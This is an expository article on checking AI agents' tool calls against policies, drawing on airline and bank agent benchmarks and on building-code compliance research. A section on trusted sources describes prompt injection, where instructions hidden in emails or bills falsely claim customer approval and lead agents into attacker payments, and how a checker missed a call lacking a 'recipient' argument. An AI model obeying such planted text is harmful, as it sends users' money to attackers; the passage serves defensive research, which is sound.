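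| Cabin class and insurance | The reservation record |
| Whether the booking is less than 24 hours old | The booking time and the current time |
| Whether the airline cancelled the flight | The flight record |
| Whether the customer has already flown part of the trip | The flight dates and the current time |

A checker needs to be given even basic facts such as the current time. Barres and colleagues show that the policy in τ²-bench gives it as 3 p.m. on 15 May 2024. *PolicyGuard* found that a checker could not verify 29 of 43 airline requirements (67.4%) from a call's arguments alone. The 29 include requirements that depend on an earlier database lookup, so a checker with access to the lookup's results could handle some of them.

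A record can also need interpretation. For example, insurance covers only some reasons for cancelling, which the encoding in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* limits to health and weather. A checker also can't verify a customer's identity in τ²-bench, because none of the airline functions can authenticate anyone. It can confirm that the reservation belongs to the user ID, but not that the customer is that user.

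Agent developers have the same choice between fixed rules and machine learning when they derive facts from records. In their audit of 160 calls, Yu and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge each call against the encoded clauses. It disagreed with their rules on 77 calls, and in 30 of those it got facts in the transcript wrong. In four cases it decided that a 23-hour-old booking had missed the 24-hour deadline. A newer model would probably make fewer mistakes, but code that subtracts one time from another would avoid this kind of deadline error entirely.

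*LedgerAgent* (2026) stores facts from tool results in typed fields, much as an enriched building model stores derived values. In one example, the agent tried to cancel a basic economy ticket. The checker blocked the call because the stored fields showed that the 24-hour period had passed, the customer had no insurance and the airline had not cancelled the flight. The checker also suggested that the agent add insurance "if eligible", which was wrong because the airline policy reprinted in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) does not allow customers to add insurance after booking.

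### Which sources to trust

NOMOS takes facts only from tool results and the customer's messages, never from the agent's own claims. The agent may be mistaken, or it may repeat a lie. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that the agent will read, such as an email or a bill. If the hidden text states that the customer has approved a transfer, the agent may treat that as true. A checker that relied on the agent's claims would then treat the attacker's text as the customer's consent.

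Yu and colleagues tested this with simulated bank customers from AgentDojo, a collection of prompt injection tests. They combined 16 ordinary tasks with nine attacks to make 144 pairs, and added false claims to the attacks, such as that the account holder had approved the payment. Without NOMOS, the attacks succeeded in 50 pairs (34.7%). With NOMOS, the agent attempted the attacker's call in 61 pairs, and NOMOS blocked it every time. The researchers wrote both the bank's policy and the false claims, and the attacks did not try to falsify the database fields that NOMOS relies on.

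Some tool results are less reliable than others. A function that reads a file returns whatever someone wrote in it. The banking rule therefore accepts a payment only if the customer named the recipient or has paid them before. This wrongly blocked a payment when a customer asked the agent to pay a bill and the account number appeared only in the bill. NOMOS could not tell a genuine account number from one that an attacker had put there.

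A fact from a trusted source can still be wrong if the software interprets the source crudely. NOMOS treated any payment to someone the customer had paid before as requested by the customer. In tests with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent, the attacks led to such payments in 11 of 140 pairs. The simulated payments totaled $41,250, including $40,000 sent during a task in which the customer had only asked a question.

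Developers also have to decide what counts as consent. The airline policy requires the agent to describe a change and get an explicit "yes" before making it. In NOMOS, each "yes" authorises one attempted change, so the agent has to ask again even if the first attempt fails. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* accepts a "yes" from anywhere earlier in the conversation and does not tie it to a particular reservation, so a customer's agreement to add a suitcase would also count as consent to a later cancellation. The NOMOS version is safer but requires the agent to ask more questions. Yu and colleagues left out the requirement to describe the change first because they thought a machine could not check it.

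The customer's messages are good evidence of consent, since only the customer can give it, but weaker evidence of other facts. A customer who wants an insurance refund could invent an illness, and the checker would have no way to detect the lie.

### When a fact is missing

Software often replaces a missing fact with a default value. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, gives the example of an agent that assumes a facility has no capacity because the facility's database has timed out. Song proposes recording one of four statuses for each fact that a rule needs. An agent checker could usefully add a fifth, for facts that the agent has not looked up:

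| Status | Airline example | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Found | The ticket is basic economy | Apply the rule |
| Nothing found | The database has no notice that the airline cancelled the flight | Decide whether the database is complete enough to rely on |
| Lookup failed | The database timed out | Try again, then ask an employee |
| Out of date | The agent has changed the reservation since looking it up | Look it up again |
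| Not looked up | The agent has not opened the reservation | Tell the agent to look it up |

Song presents this as a design method and has not tested it in a controlled experiment. The distinctions are still useful because each status needs a different response.

"Nothing found" is the hardest status to interpret. *VIGIL* (2026) treats the log of an agent's own calls as complete, so if the log contains no network call, the agent did not make one. The same reasoning is riskier with facts about the outside world, because an airline might have cancelled a flight a minute ago and not yet updated the database. Similarly, the Tel Aviv export lacked some walls that were in the architect's model.

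A checker therefore needs "unknown" as a separate verdict. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (2026) keeps one list of confirmed violations and another of unknown facts. If $V$ is the set of violations and $U$ is the set of required facts that are still unknown, then

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{fail} & \text{if } V \neq \varnothing, \\ \text{hold} & \text{if } V = \varnothing \text{ and } U \neq \varnothing, \\ \text{pass} & \text{if } V = U = \varnothing. \end{cases}$$

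The paper also requires a pass to meet a completeness condition that depends on the field. Reporting an unknown as a pass would hide possible violations. A hold differs from a failure in that someone has to find a fact rather than change the design or the action. Commercial building software already makes this distinction. Solibri's *Rule Template Result Severities* lists "Missing Parameter Data" separately from "Too Narrow Door".

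NOMOS has no "hold" verdict, so when a fact is missing, a precondition blocks the call and a prohibition lets it through. The prohibition's behavior allowed attacks to succeed in another AgentDojo test, which simulates the workplace messaging service Slack. A prohibition on unknown recipients checked an argument called "recipient", but one function it covered had no argument with that name, so the rule let the call through. Yu and colleagues replaced the condition with a broader one that examined every argument naming a target. The number of attacks that succeeded through an executed call fell from 15 in 105 pairs to none, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 57.1% to 14.3%. The new condition was stricter in other ways too, so not all of that drop came from handling the missing argument.

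A "hold" verdict could partly avoid this problem by sending the agent to find the missing fact. If the company decides to let an action proceed without a fact, the record should show that. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a checker that stores counts of an agent's recent calls in a separate database. For less strict roles, the checker treats the counts as zero if that database fails, but it records the affected rules as "not evaluated" instead of "passed". An agent could exceed its limit on repeated calls during the failure, but an auditor could see that the checker had not applied the limit.

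Holding uncertain cases can make the remaining decisions more accurate. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker for financial claims that accepts a claim only if it passes every relevant test, and abstains if evidence is missing. On one set of answers from financial agents, 76.7% of the claims it accepted were correct, compared with 56.4% for a language model acting as judge. The checker reached a decision on 81.2% of the claims, so some of the improvement may have come from avoiding hard cases. If an airline's checker held a similar share of calls, nearly one in five would need further work. Reviewing each one would take a lot of staff time, but much less would be needed if the agent could settle most of them with another lookup.

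## Handling clauses that call for judgement

English guidance for health buildings recommends a "safe and secure" children's play area next to every main waiting area. Software can measure the play area and find the doors around it. But even with every dimension, it can't tell whether the area is safe, because the guidance doesn't specify what "safe" requires. An agent checker would have the same problem with a clause such as "Offer compensation only where reasonable". (This clause is an invented example. The τ²-bench airline policy sets fixed amounts and conditions instead.)

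### Open texture and other unclear wording

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in the 1940s to describe how even a word people use without difficulty can become uncertain when something unforeseen happens. "Gold" has a clear meaning today, but chemists might find a substance that passes every test for gold and also emits an unknown kind of radiation. Nobody has decided whether that would be gold, and nobody can write a definition that covers every such surprise.

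The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in 1961. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) explains that Hart thought a general legal term has a "core of settled meaning" and a "penumbra of doubt". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers cars, but it may not cover bicycles, toy cars or a tank on a war memorial, so a judge has to decide. Hart used "open texture" more loosely than Waismann, since whoever wrote the ban could easily have foreseen bicycles.

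Wording can be unclear in other ways too. *Using Machine Learning for Automated Detection of Ambiguity in Building Requirements* (Zhang and Ma, 2023) describes six types of ambiguity that researchers have found in software requirements. The table adds open texture. The bath example comes from the paper, and most of the others are invented.

| Problem | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
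| Lexical ambiguity: a word has two meanings | "Doors must be light" (in weight or colour) | A definition |
| Structural ambiguity: a phrase can attach to two things | "Rooms beside corridors with windows need blinds" | New word order |
| Semantic ambiguity: a sentence has two logical forms | "All wards must have access to a garden" (one shared garden or one each) | More exact wording |
| Referential ambiguity: a word could refer to two things | "If a lift opens onto a lobby, it must have a smoke detector" | Naming the object |
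| Incompleteness: the rule lacks information | "Additional space may be required for special baths" | The missing details |
| Vagueness: the term has borderline cases | "Sufficient" space beside a bed | A limit or a judgement |
| Open texture: a new case raises a doubt | A delivery robot enters a park that bans vehicles | A decision about the new case |

Clearer drafting can usually fix the first five problems, but vagueness and open texture are more likely to need judgement. Incompleteness is a gap in the rule itself, so adding missing facts to the building model through semantic enrichment cannot fill it.

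Zhang and Ma read 464 sentences from two English healthcare documents and found more than one valid reading for 237 of them (51%). They trained a simple text classifier to find such sentences. One version caught 99.0% of the ambiguous sentences, and 71.1% of the sentences it flagged were ambiguous. At those rates, it would flag about 330 of the 464 sentences, so a person would still have a lot to read. A current language model could probably do better and also explain the competing readings.

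*Unpacking Ambiguity in Building Requirements to Support Automated Compliance Checking* (2023) found that regulators leave some clauses unclear deliberately, while others are unclear because of careless language, unwritten knowledge or the particular needs of automated checking. *Automated compliance checking in healthcare building design* (Soliman-Junior, Tzortzopoulos and colleagues, 2021) similarly distinguishes natural from artificial subjectivity. It classifies "safe and secure" as natural, because safety is abstract and nobody can measure it directly. It classifies "adequate sound insulation" as artificial, because sound is measurable and another official document already sets acceptable levels.

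In one study of about 3,800 requirements from five UK documents, researchers judged 49.7% subjective and couldn't express 53% as logical rules. The 53% includes requirements that didn't fit a logical rule for any reason, although Zhang and Ma cite it as the share of rules that may be ambiguous. A clause without numbers doesn't necessarily need judgement, because about a quarter of the non-numerical requirements were objective, such as one against connecting doors between adjacent examination rooms.

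### Why a building code may leave "adequate" undefined

A performance-based code states what a building must achieve and lets the designer choose how. *Automated Building Code Compliance Checking* describes New Zealand's code as it stood in 2013, when it had 35 technical clauses on matters such as fire safety, moisture and access. Each clause stated what the building had to do and gave performance criteria, some with numbers and some without.

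Designers could comply in two ways. An "Acceptable Solution" followed detailed instructions published alongside the code and therefore counted as compliant. An "Alternative Solution" departed from the instructions, so the designer had to prove that it worked, usually with calculations or simulations and an outside review.

These two routes change what a failed check means. Suppose an Acceptable Solution limits an escape route to 20 metres and a design has one of 24 metres. Software can report that the design departs from the Acceptable Solution, but not that it breaks the code, because sprinklers or an extra exit might make the building just as safe. An engineer has to examine the evidence for that.

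A fixed dimension would rule out good designs that the code's writers never imagined. Healthcare designers interviewed for *Designers' perspective on the use of automation to support regulatory compliance* (Soliman-Junior and Tzortzopoulos) saw some subjectivity as necessary for creative work. Broad wording can also have a political purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who disagree about the details of a law may still vote for a vague version, because each expects their own reading to prevail. A deliberately vague clause may therefore conceal an unresolved disagreement.

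### Five ways to handle a judgement clause

The table applies five methods to the two example clauses. The specific limits are invented.

| Method | "Safe and secure" play area | "Offer compensation only where reasonable" |
|---|---|---|
| Send it to a person | A plan reviewer studies the drawings | An employee approves or refuses the offer |
| Use a measurable substitute | Reception staff can see 90% of the area, and it has no door to the street | The airline caused a delay of at least three hours |
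| Check that someone considered the required factors | The designer comments on supervision, exits, traffic and hazards | The agent records the cause, the length of the delay, the customer's loss and any earlier payment |
| Rewrite the clause | The health department replaces "safe and secure" with specific requirements | The airline publishes a table of delays and amounts |
| Let a language model judge | A model examines the plans and gives a verdict with reasons | A model reads the conversation and the records before the agent makes an offer |

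A person can notice problems that nobody wrote down, such as a route from the play area to the toilets that crosses the ambulance entrance, and can take responsibility for the decision. But the organisation pays for staff time, the customer may have to wait, and experts may disagree. Signs that the review is failing include a growing queue and approvals that take only a few seconds each. Software can reduce the work by collecting the relevant facts first.

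A measurable substitute is much faster to check than a clause that needs a professional's judgement, and designers can check it themselves before submitting. In *Experiences on Converting Interpretative Regulations into Computable Rules*, Hjelseth (2012) sorted 680 requirements from ISO 21542, an international accessibility standard. Software could check 57% directly and another 26% through substitutes. For example, "well illuminated" became a minimum light level, "slip-resistant" became a friction coefficient, and "easy to open and close" became a list of approved products. The remaining 17% would go to a professional.

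Hjelseth named these quantities but left the limits blank, as in "x lux" for a sign. The 26% therefore covers clauses where a substitute looked possible, and someone still has to choose and justify each limit. A bad substitute is hard to detect because the checker reports a normal pass. The evidence may appear only later, as accidents, complaints or a suspicious number of designs just inside the limit.

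New Zealand's code suggests a safer way to use a substitute, which is to treat it as sufficient but not necessary. The airline's checker could allow any offer that follows an airline-caused delay of three hours or more, and send other offers to an employee instead of blocking them. This prevents most false blocks, but the checker would still allow a case that meets the limit for a bad reason.

Heydari and Leowald propose checking the structure of a judgement. One of their examples is a five-factor test that US courts use to decide whether an activity affects interstate commerce enough for Congress to regulate it. For each factor, a language model records "supports", "opposes" or "neutral" and writes a reason. Ordinary software then checks that every factor has an answer and that the answers are consistent and in the right order, but it doesn't check whether they are right. The proposal is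 theoretical, and they have not yet compared it with other systems.

For compensation, the checker could compare the stated delay and any earlier payments with the airline's records. It could confirm only that the agent had written something about the customer's loss and weighed the factors. These checks would stop the agent from forgetting a factor and show a reviewer which step to dispute, but a poor argument would pass if it filled every field. If that happened, the agent would probably give nearly identical explanations in very different cases.

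Everyone can read a rewritten clause, whereas a substitute may exist only inside the checker. The rule's owner also has to approve the rewrite. Soliman-Junior and colleagues recommend rewriting artificially subjective clauses and keeping naturally subjective ones only where they are essential. The healthcare guidance already does part of this for play areas, so nobody has to judge what size is adequate. It recommends 2 square metres per child, with space for one child per ten waiting places and for at least three children. A waiting area with 60 places should therefore have a play area for six children, which is 12 square metres.

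The guidance could similarly require a barrier and a clear view from reception, which would leave less for the reviewer to decide but make the rule less flexible. If many designers request exemptions for good designs, the new wording is probably too rigid.

A language model can consider circumstances that a list of factors omits, and it can answer during the customer's conversation. However, the verdict may depend on which model the company uses or how it words the prompt. Repeating the same case, or giving it to a different model, can expose this problem. If all the models make the same mistake, the company will find it only by comparing their verdicts with people's decisions.

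### Testing a substitute on unforeseen cases

A limit substituted for a clause can pass a case that defeats the clause's purpose or reject one that serves it well. A tester has to write down the purpose before looking for either kind of error.

One of Hjelseth's own substitutes fails this test. ISO 21542 requires a powered swing door to wait for "sufficient time" before closing, so that people can pass safely and the door can detect anyone lying in the way. Hjelseth replaces this with a maximum time in seconds, so a door that closed immediately would comply, even though it could hit someone who walks slowly. A minimum time would fix that, but even a long delay wouldn't protect a person who had collapsed in the doorway, so the door also needs a sensor.

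The standard also recommends putting accessible parking spaces "as close as possible" to the entrance, and Hjelseth's substitute is a maximum distance. With a limit of 50 metres, a garage with free space 10 metres from the door would pass even if its accessible spaces were 49 metres away, while a cramped site where the nearest possible space is 60 metres away would fail. A better substitute would require every accessible space to be closer than every ordinary one. Even this rule could fail, for example if the nearest spaces have car chargers with cables lying across the wheelchair route, a problem that might not have been foreseen when the standard came out in 2011.

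The three-hour limit for airline compensation has similar problems:

| Case | Three-hour limit | Is an offer reasonable? |
|---|---|---|
| A four-hour delay makes the customer miss a connection | Allow | Yes |
| A delay of 2 hours 50 minutes makes the customer miss the last train and pay for a hotel | Block | Probably |
| The airline announced a four-hour change a month ago, and the customer accepted it | Allow | Probably not |
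| The customer's own AI agent claims again for a delay that a travel agency has already settled | Allow | No |

The airline could fix the last two cases by excluding accepted changes and checking for earlier payments. Lowering the limit to two hours would allow an offer in the hotel case, but someone with a shorter delay could suffer the same loss. An employee should probably decide cases like that.

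People can also exploit a fixed limit. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that no fixed measure can keep up with people who adapt to it. Once customers know about the three-hour limit, some will describe their delays as longer than three hours. A company can't foresee every case, but it can regularly have an employee review a sample of the cases that passed, without seeing the checker's verdict. Cases just above the limit and unusual cases deserve the most attention.

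### How much interpreters disagree about rules for AI

He et al. measured how unclear wording affects AI judges. They adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in 2023. One rule requires a response to "minimize overall threats to humanity". They then asked language models whether the responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. The main test set had 5,000 conversations.

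Their measure of disagreement is Shannon entropy. If $p_y$ is the share of interpreters who give verdict $y$, then

$$H = -\sum_y p_y \log_2 p_y.$$

With two possible verdicts, the entropy is 0 if the interpreters all agree and 1 if they split evenly. For twelve interpreters, an 11-to-1 split has an entropy of 0.41, and an 8-to-4 split has 0.92. A rule's score is its average entropy over all the conversations.

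One experiment used five open-weight models with 27 to 70 billion parameters as interpreters. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule that responses must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

He and colleagues then tried to constrain interpretation by telling every model to use the same interpretive strategy on the five rules with the most disagreement. They tested 12 strategies adapted from legal practice, including a narrow reading based on the rule's text and a broad reading based on its purpose. Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models received no strategy. The best strategy depended on the rule, and only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

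Restricting the set of strategies can increase entropy, although they argue that in principle it can't. If three interpreters accept a response and one rejects it, the entropy is 0.81. Removing two of those who accept it leaves an even split, which raises the entropy to 1. A company therefore has to test whether an instruction reduces disagreement about the company's own clause.

Their other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, played 12 interpreters by following each strategy in turn. A smaller model saw three conversations that had divided the interpreters and suggested ten new wordings. The software kept the wording with the lowest average entropy and repeated the process for up to ten rounds. A second method trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning and also rewarded it for making fewer edits. The table shows the selected revisions, with some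 wording shortened:

| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, property and other rights | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Do not include content that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
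| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

The first three revisions turned a duty into a prohibition, which may explain much of the improvement. A pancake recipe does nothing to oppose torture, so interpreters could disagree about whether it meets the original rule, but it clearly meets the revised one because it doesn't promote torture. The revised rule is easier to apply but requires less. For each selected revision, most of the seven people who compared the meanings found no substantial change. He and colleagues do describe a change in the torture rule's meaning, although their discussion swaps the old and new wordings.

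Low entropy shows that interpreters agree, but they may agree on the wrong reading. A rule that every possible response satisfied would have zero entropy. He et al. acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee the meaning the rule's author intended. The scores for the revised rules also come from one model under 12 sets of instructions, so they don't show that different models or people would agree. The mathematical framework covers sequences of agent actions, but the experiments used only chat, with models that are now old.

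An airline could still use the measure by asking several current models whether compensation was reasonable in a hundred past cases. If the models disagreed about most of them, the airline should probably rewrite the clause. If they disagreed about only a few, it could send those cases to an employee.

### Whether judgement can be encoded at all

Li argues that turning some kinds of judgement into rules destroys the judgement. The main example is an oncologist planning treatment for a 72-year-old with lung cancer, whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. The patient may never have said what "quality of life" means to them, and may work it out only while talking to the doctor, so nobody could have written the answer down beforehand.

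Li also distinguishes missing information from conflicting interpretations. A scan can supply missing information, but more data won't settle a disagreement between two people who know all the facts and differ about what fairness requires. In the hospital, for example, one reviewer might think a "safe" play area only has to prevent injuries, while another thinks it must also keep strangers out.

Li's paper is a philosophical argument, so it can't show how well current models make such judgements. But part of the argument doesn't depend on how good the models are, because law or professional practice may still require a named person to take responsibility for a decision. The argument also gives a good reason for someone with authority to decide what "safe" covers, though that person may not need to decide every later case.

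Heydari and Leowald accept that software can't prove a contested judgement correct. They reply that it can still check the argument's structure, and that past decisions gradually reduce the number of contested cases. For the second point they draw on the philosopher John Horty's theory of precedent, in which each decision ranks some reasons above others. Suppose a court bans a moped from the park because its danger to pedestrians outweighs its recreational use. That ranking affects later cases:

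- A motorised scooter poses the same danger, so the court must ban it too.
- A child's tricycle is recreational and poses no such danger, so the court must allow it.
- An ambulance raises a reason that no court has weighed, so the court can decide either way, and its decision extends the ranking.

An airline could record its employees' reasons in the same way. If an employee had decided that an unavoidable hotel bill justified an offer despite a short delay, the checker could allow the next offer with the same reasons. A case with a new reason would go to an employee. This would catch some unforeseen cases that a three-hour limit would miss, but only if someone noticed and recorded the new reason. Deciding whether a scooter is dangerous or a hotel bill is unavoidable can itself take judgement.

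Precedents can also change. Heydari and Leowald mention a US case in which an appeals court ruled that a dredge was not a vessel, because an earlier court had reached that conclusion about a similar platform. The Supreme Court later ruled that the dredge was a vessel. A checker that had stored the earlier decision would have kept applying it until someone updated the record.

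## Measuring and settling disagreement between experts

Experts disagree even about rules that mostly set exact measurements. In the AutoCodes trial, whose first phase ended in January 2012, 13 American building authorities reviewed the same 137 plan sheets for a large Target store. They checked only access and exits, which the building code regulates largely through distances and other geometry. One authority raised a single issue and another raised 43.

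### Thirteen reviews of one store

Fiatech, an industry technology group, ran the trial with the International Code Council, which publishes the model codes that most American communities use. The rules came from two chapters of the 2009 International Building Code, according to the council's *Code Council, Fiatech Partner to Complete First Phase of Automated Code Checking* (2012). The authorities included Houston, Philadelphia and San Jose. In *Making the Case for Automated BIM Review*, an article in the construction magazine ENR, committee member Bill Gould explained that the other counts were scattered between 1 and 43, so the two extremes were not outliers. The trial's final report concluded that "review inconsistency is the norm, not the exception".

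The organisers had planned to use the human reviews as a baseline for testing software. When the reviews proved erratic, they dropped several planned rounds of adjusting the software's rules.

The counts don't show how often two authorities disagreed about the same clause. One reviewer might cover all the narrow doors in the store in one comment, while another writes a comment for each door. Two authorities that each raised ten issues could have found entirely different faults. Gould also told ENR that nobody knew what each reviewer had checked, so the authority with one issue may have read the code leniently, worked quickly or skipped some sheets. Local amendments to the model code could also explain some of the difference.

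The people who publicised the result had an interest in it. Target had complained to Fiatech that erratic reviews were delaying its stores, and Gould was director of marketing at Avolve, which supplied plan-review software for the trial. Their interest is a reason to want better data, but not enough reason to dismiss a range of 1 to 43.

At least one of the reviewers' errors was an oversight. According to ENR's *Minutes, Not Hours*, the software found a ramp that was too short. The human reviewers had all missed it, so they agreed with each other but were wrong. But the software wrongly failed a mechanical room under the rules for public spaces because the building model didn't label the room's use.

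A better test of interpretation would give every authority the same list of objects and clauses, state the measurements, and ask for a verdict on each. Differences in thoroughness and in how reviewers group their comments would then matter much less.

### Inconsistent inspections in Utah

The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review's *2024 Periodic Review Building Inspection* (2025) found that the profession's main problem was excessive variation between municipalities in how inspectors interpret and enforce the state's building code. Most municipalities enforced the code accurately and consistently, but a few caused most of the complaints. Some builders said they add $10,000 to $15,000 to their bids in those places. Builders also described inspectors who demanded corrections to work that had apparently passed an earlier inspection.

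This evidence comes mainly from interviews, and nobody sent several inspectors to the same house to compare their findings. Builders also have more reason to complain about a strict inspector than a lax one. According to state records, only eight complaints between 2017 and 2022 led to action against an inspector, although the Office thinks that number understates the problem because builders fear retaliation.

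Where the code reasonably allows two readings, the Office approves of inspectors choosing the stricter one when safety requires it and the looser one when strictness would only add cost. Some of the disagreement a survey detects may therefore be sensible discretion.

### What shared definitions can fix

In *Encoding legislation*, Witt, Huggins and colleagues (2023) measured how much legally trained people differ when they turn the same text into code. Three research assistants encoded parts of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a rule language with symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In the first week they worked alone on four exceptions to copyright infringement, such as copying for research or study. At the start of the second week they spent two hours agreeing on a list of key terms, then separately encoded three other sections of the Act.

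For each pair of coders, the researchers calculated

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\text{number of items both coders wrote}}{\text{average number of items per coder}}.$$

If one coder defines 60 terms and another defines 40, with ten in common, the similarity is 10/50, or 20%. The researchers then standardised capital letters and tenses in the code, removed words such as "the", repaired rules that wouldn't run, and recalculated the similarity.

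| Average similarity | Week 1, no agreed terms | Week 2, agreed terms |
|---|---|---|
| Terms, as written | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Terms, after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Rules, as written | 0% | 1.0% |
| Rules, after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

Much of the original difference was in spelling and style, since tidying alone raised the first week's term similarity from about 4% to 40%. An agreed list of terms also settles how finely to divide a phrase. In the first week, one coder used a single term for "research or study", while another used eight, including separate terms for research, study, teaching and lecturing.

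The agreed terms increased agreement on the rules much less, because people can combine the same terms in different ways. Some of these differences are harmless. For example, the Act gives authors a rental right that doesn't cover computer programs. One coder added the condition "not a computer program" to the main rule, and another wrote a separate exception. Both versions are valid, but the measure counts them as different.

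Other differences could change the result, and a list of terms would not settle them. One section lists matters that a decision-maker "shall" consider when judging whether copying is fair. Two coders recorded these as obligations and the third did not. The Act also requires "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work in some cases. The coders could agree on a name for that condition, but someone still has to decide what is sufficient, so the coders marked such vague terms for human interpretation.

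Coders can also write similar code that is wrong. One coder combined "research" and "study" into a single term, which risked misstating the law because an Australian court had considered them separately. If all three coders had done the same, their similarity score would have risen despite that risk.

The experiment had only three participants, and the sections they encoded in the second week may have been easier. Some of the improvement was almost automatic, since the meeting supplied the names that the measure counts. The results are still a useful warning about agent checkers. In the NOMOS checker, for example, two engineers could both use the single name for "the customer has confirmed" and disagree about whether one confirmation covers two changes.

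### Scoring disagreement about cases

*A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) compares readers' verdicts instead of their code. Its measure, DELTA, needs a policy, a set of concrete cases and a group of raters. Each rater answers two questions about each case, whether the policy permits it and whether the policy prohibits it.

A rater who answers "yes" and then "no" gets a score of 1 for that case, and one who answers "no" and then "yes" gets 0. A rater who gives the same answer to both questions gets 0.5, because they can't say which way the policy applies. For example, a school might ban students from using AI for homework. If a student uses AI to quiz herself on the course, a rater may think the policy neither permits nor prohibits this.

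Let $p$ be the average score for a case. If we draw two verdicts at random, the chance that they conflict is $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half. DELTA doubles this to get a scale from 0 to 1:

$$d = 4p(1-p).$$

If seven of ten raters firmly say "permitted" and three firmly say "prohibited", then $p = 0.7$ and $d = 4 \times 0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.84$. Even one firm dissenter among ten gives $d = 0.36$. A policy's overall score is the average of $d$ across the cases.

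The measure of entropy that He and colleagues used for AI rules would give a similar result, 0.88, for a seven-to-three split. DELTA also separates people who are unsure from people who are sure and disagree. If $x_k$ is the score from rater $k$, $n$ is the number of raters and $s^2$ is the variance of their scores, then

$$4p(1-p) = \underbrace{\frac{4}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} x_k(1-x_k)}_{\text{individual uncertainty}} + \underbrace{4s^2}_{\text{difference between raters}}.$$

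Three groups of ten raters can have the same total for very different reasons:

| Verdicts | Individual uncertainty | Difference between raters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 permitted, 3 prohibited | 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 6 permitted, 2 prohibited, 2 unsure | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 4 permitted, 6 unsure | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Uncertainty and disagreement may need different remedies. Dong and colleagues describe a 2023 study by Chen and Zhang in which extra context reduced people's uncertainty, while discussion reduced the disagreement between them. Using the same remedy for both tended to improve one and worsen the other. An airline whose employees were mostly unsure about a case could start by giving them more facts, but if they were confident and divided, it would need a discussion or a ruling.

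Collecting enough human verdicts is expensive, so Dong and colleagues also tried simulated raters. One language model invented the cases and the raters, and another answered as each rater. The raters included a university administrator and a student activist. To test the method, they wrote 20 university speech policies and took 20 cases from real campus disputes. Thirty American adults, balanced by political party, rated each policy. The simulated raters' ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the human ranking. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, and 0 would mean no relationship. Asking a model directly about each policy's ambiguity worked much less well.

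A correlation of 0.48 is only moderate, and it comes from one subject and 20 policies. Simulated raters may misrepresent the people they imitate, especially groups that rarely appear in the model's training data. The verdicts came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, and a current model might do better. The scores are relative, so a company can compare two clauses only if it uses the same cases and raters for both. Simulated raters could help an airline choose which clauses its employees should discuss first, but a low score wouldn't prove that a clause is clear.

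Dong and colleagues also tested the common defence that vague wording helps opponents agree. In four sets of statements from online public consultations, the more ambiguous statements did not get broader support across opposing groups. Lawmakers bargaining over a bill may behave differently, but the result is a reason to doubt that vagueness always leads to agreement.

### One clause, two violation rates

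The airline policy's confirmation clause requires a "yes" from the customer before any change. Suppose the agent describes two cancellations, the customer says "yes" once, and the agent cancels both bookings. The second cancellation breaks the policy if each change needs its own confirmation, but not if one "yes" can cover everything the agent has just described.

The wording leaves room for both readings. In a copy of the original policy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, the clause applies to "any actions that update the booking database". The plural could mean a group of changes or each change separately. Yu and colleagues think the wording supports separate confirmations, and they used that reading for their main results. They also recalculated the share of database changes that broke an encoded clause under the other reading:

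| | One "yes" per change | One "yes" per described group |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, without the checker | 66.3% | 36.8% |
| Airline, with the checker | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Retail, without the checker | 30.8% | 13.6% |
| Retail, with the checker | 6.9% | 5.3% |

The agent and its conversations were the same in both columns. Of the 234 airline violations without the checker, about 104 no longer count as violations under the second reading. The checker reduces airline violations by a factor of 26 under the first reading and 14 under the second. For the shop, the factors are 4.5 and 2.6.

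One of their other conclusions depends on the reading. The checker's 6.8-point gain in retail tasks completed without a violation shrinks to 0.7 points with group confirmations, a difference that could easily be chance. A company that published only one of these comparisons would mislead readers about what its checker had achieved.

Disagreement also makes it hard to check the checker. Yu and colleagues sorted the 77 audited calls on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had disagreed with their hand-written rules by cause:

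| Cause | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| How many changes one "yes" covers | 24 |
| Whether the agent had described the change properly first | 19 |
| Claude got a fact wrong | 30 |
| The hand-written rules were wrong | 3 |
| Unresolved | 1 |

Only the first two rows, 43 cases in all, are disagreements about what the policy means. A better language model could fix many of the 30 factual errors, and a programmer can correct the rules, but the airline has to decide what it means by "confirmation."

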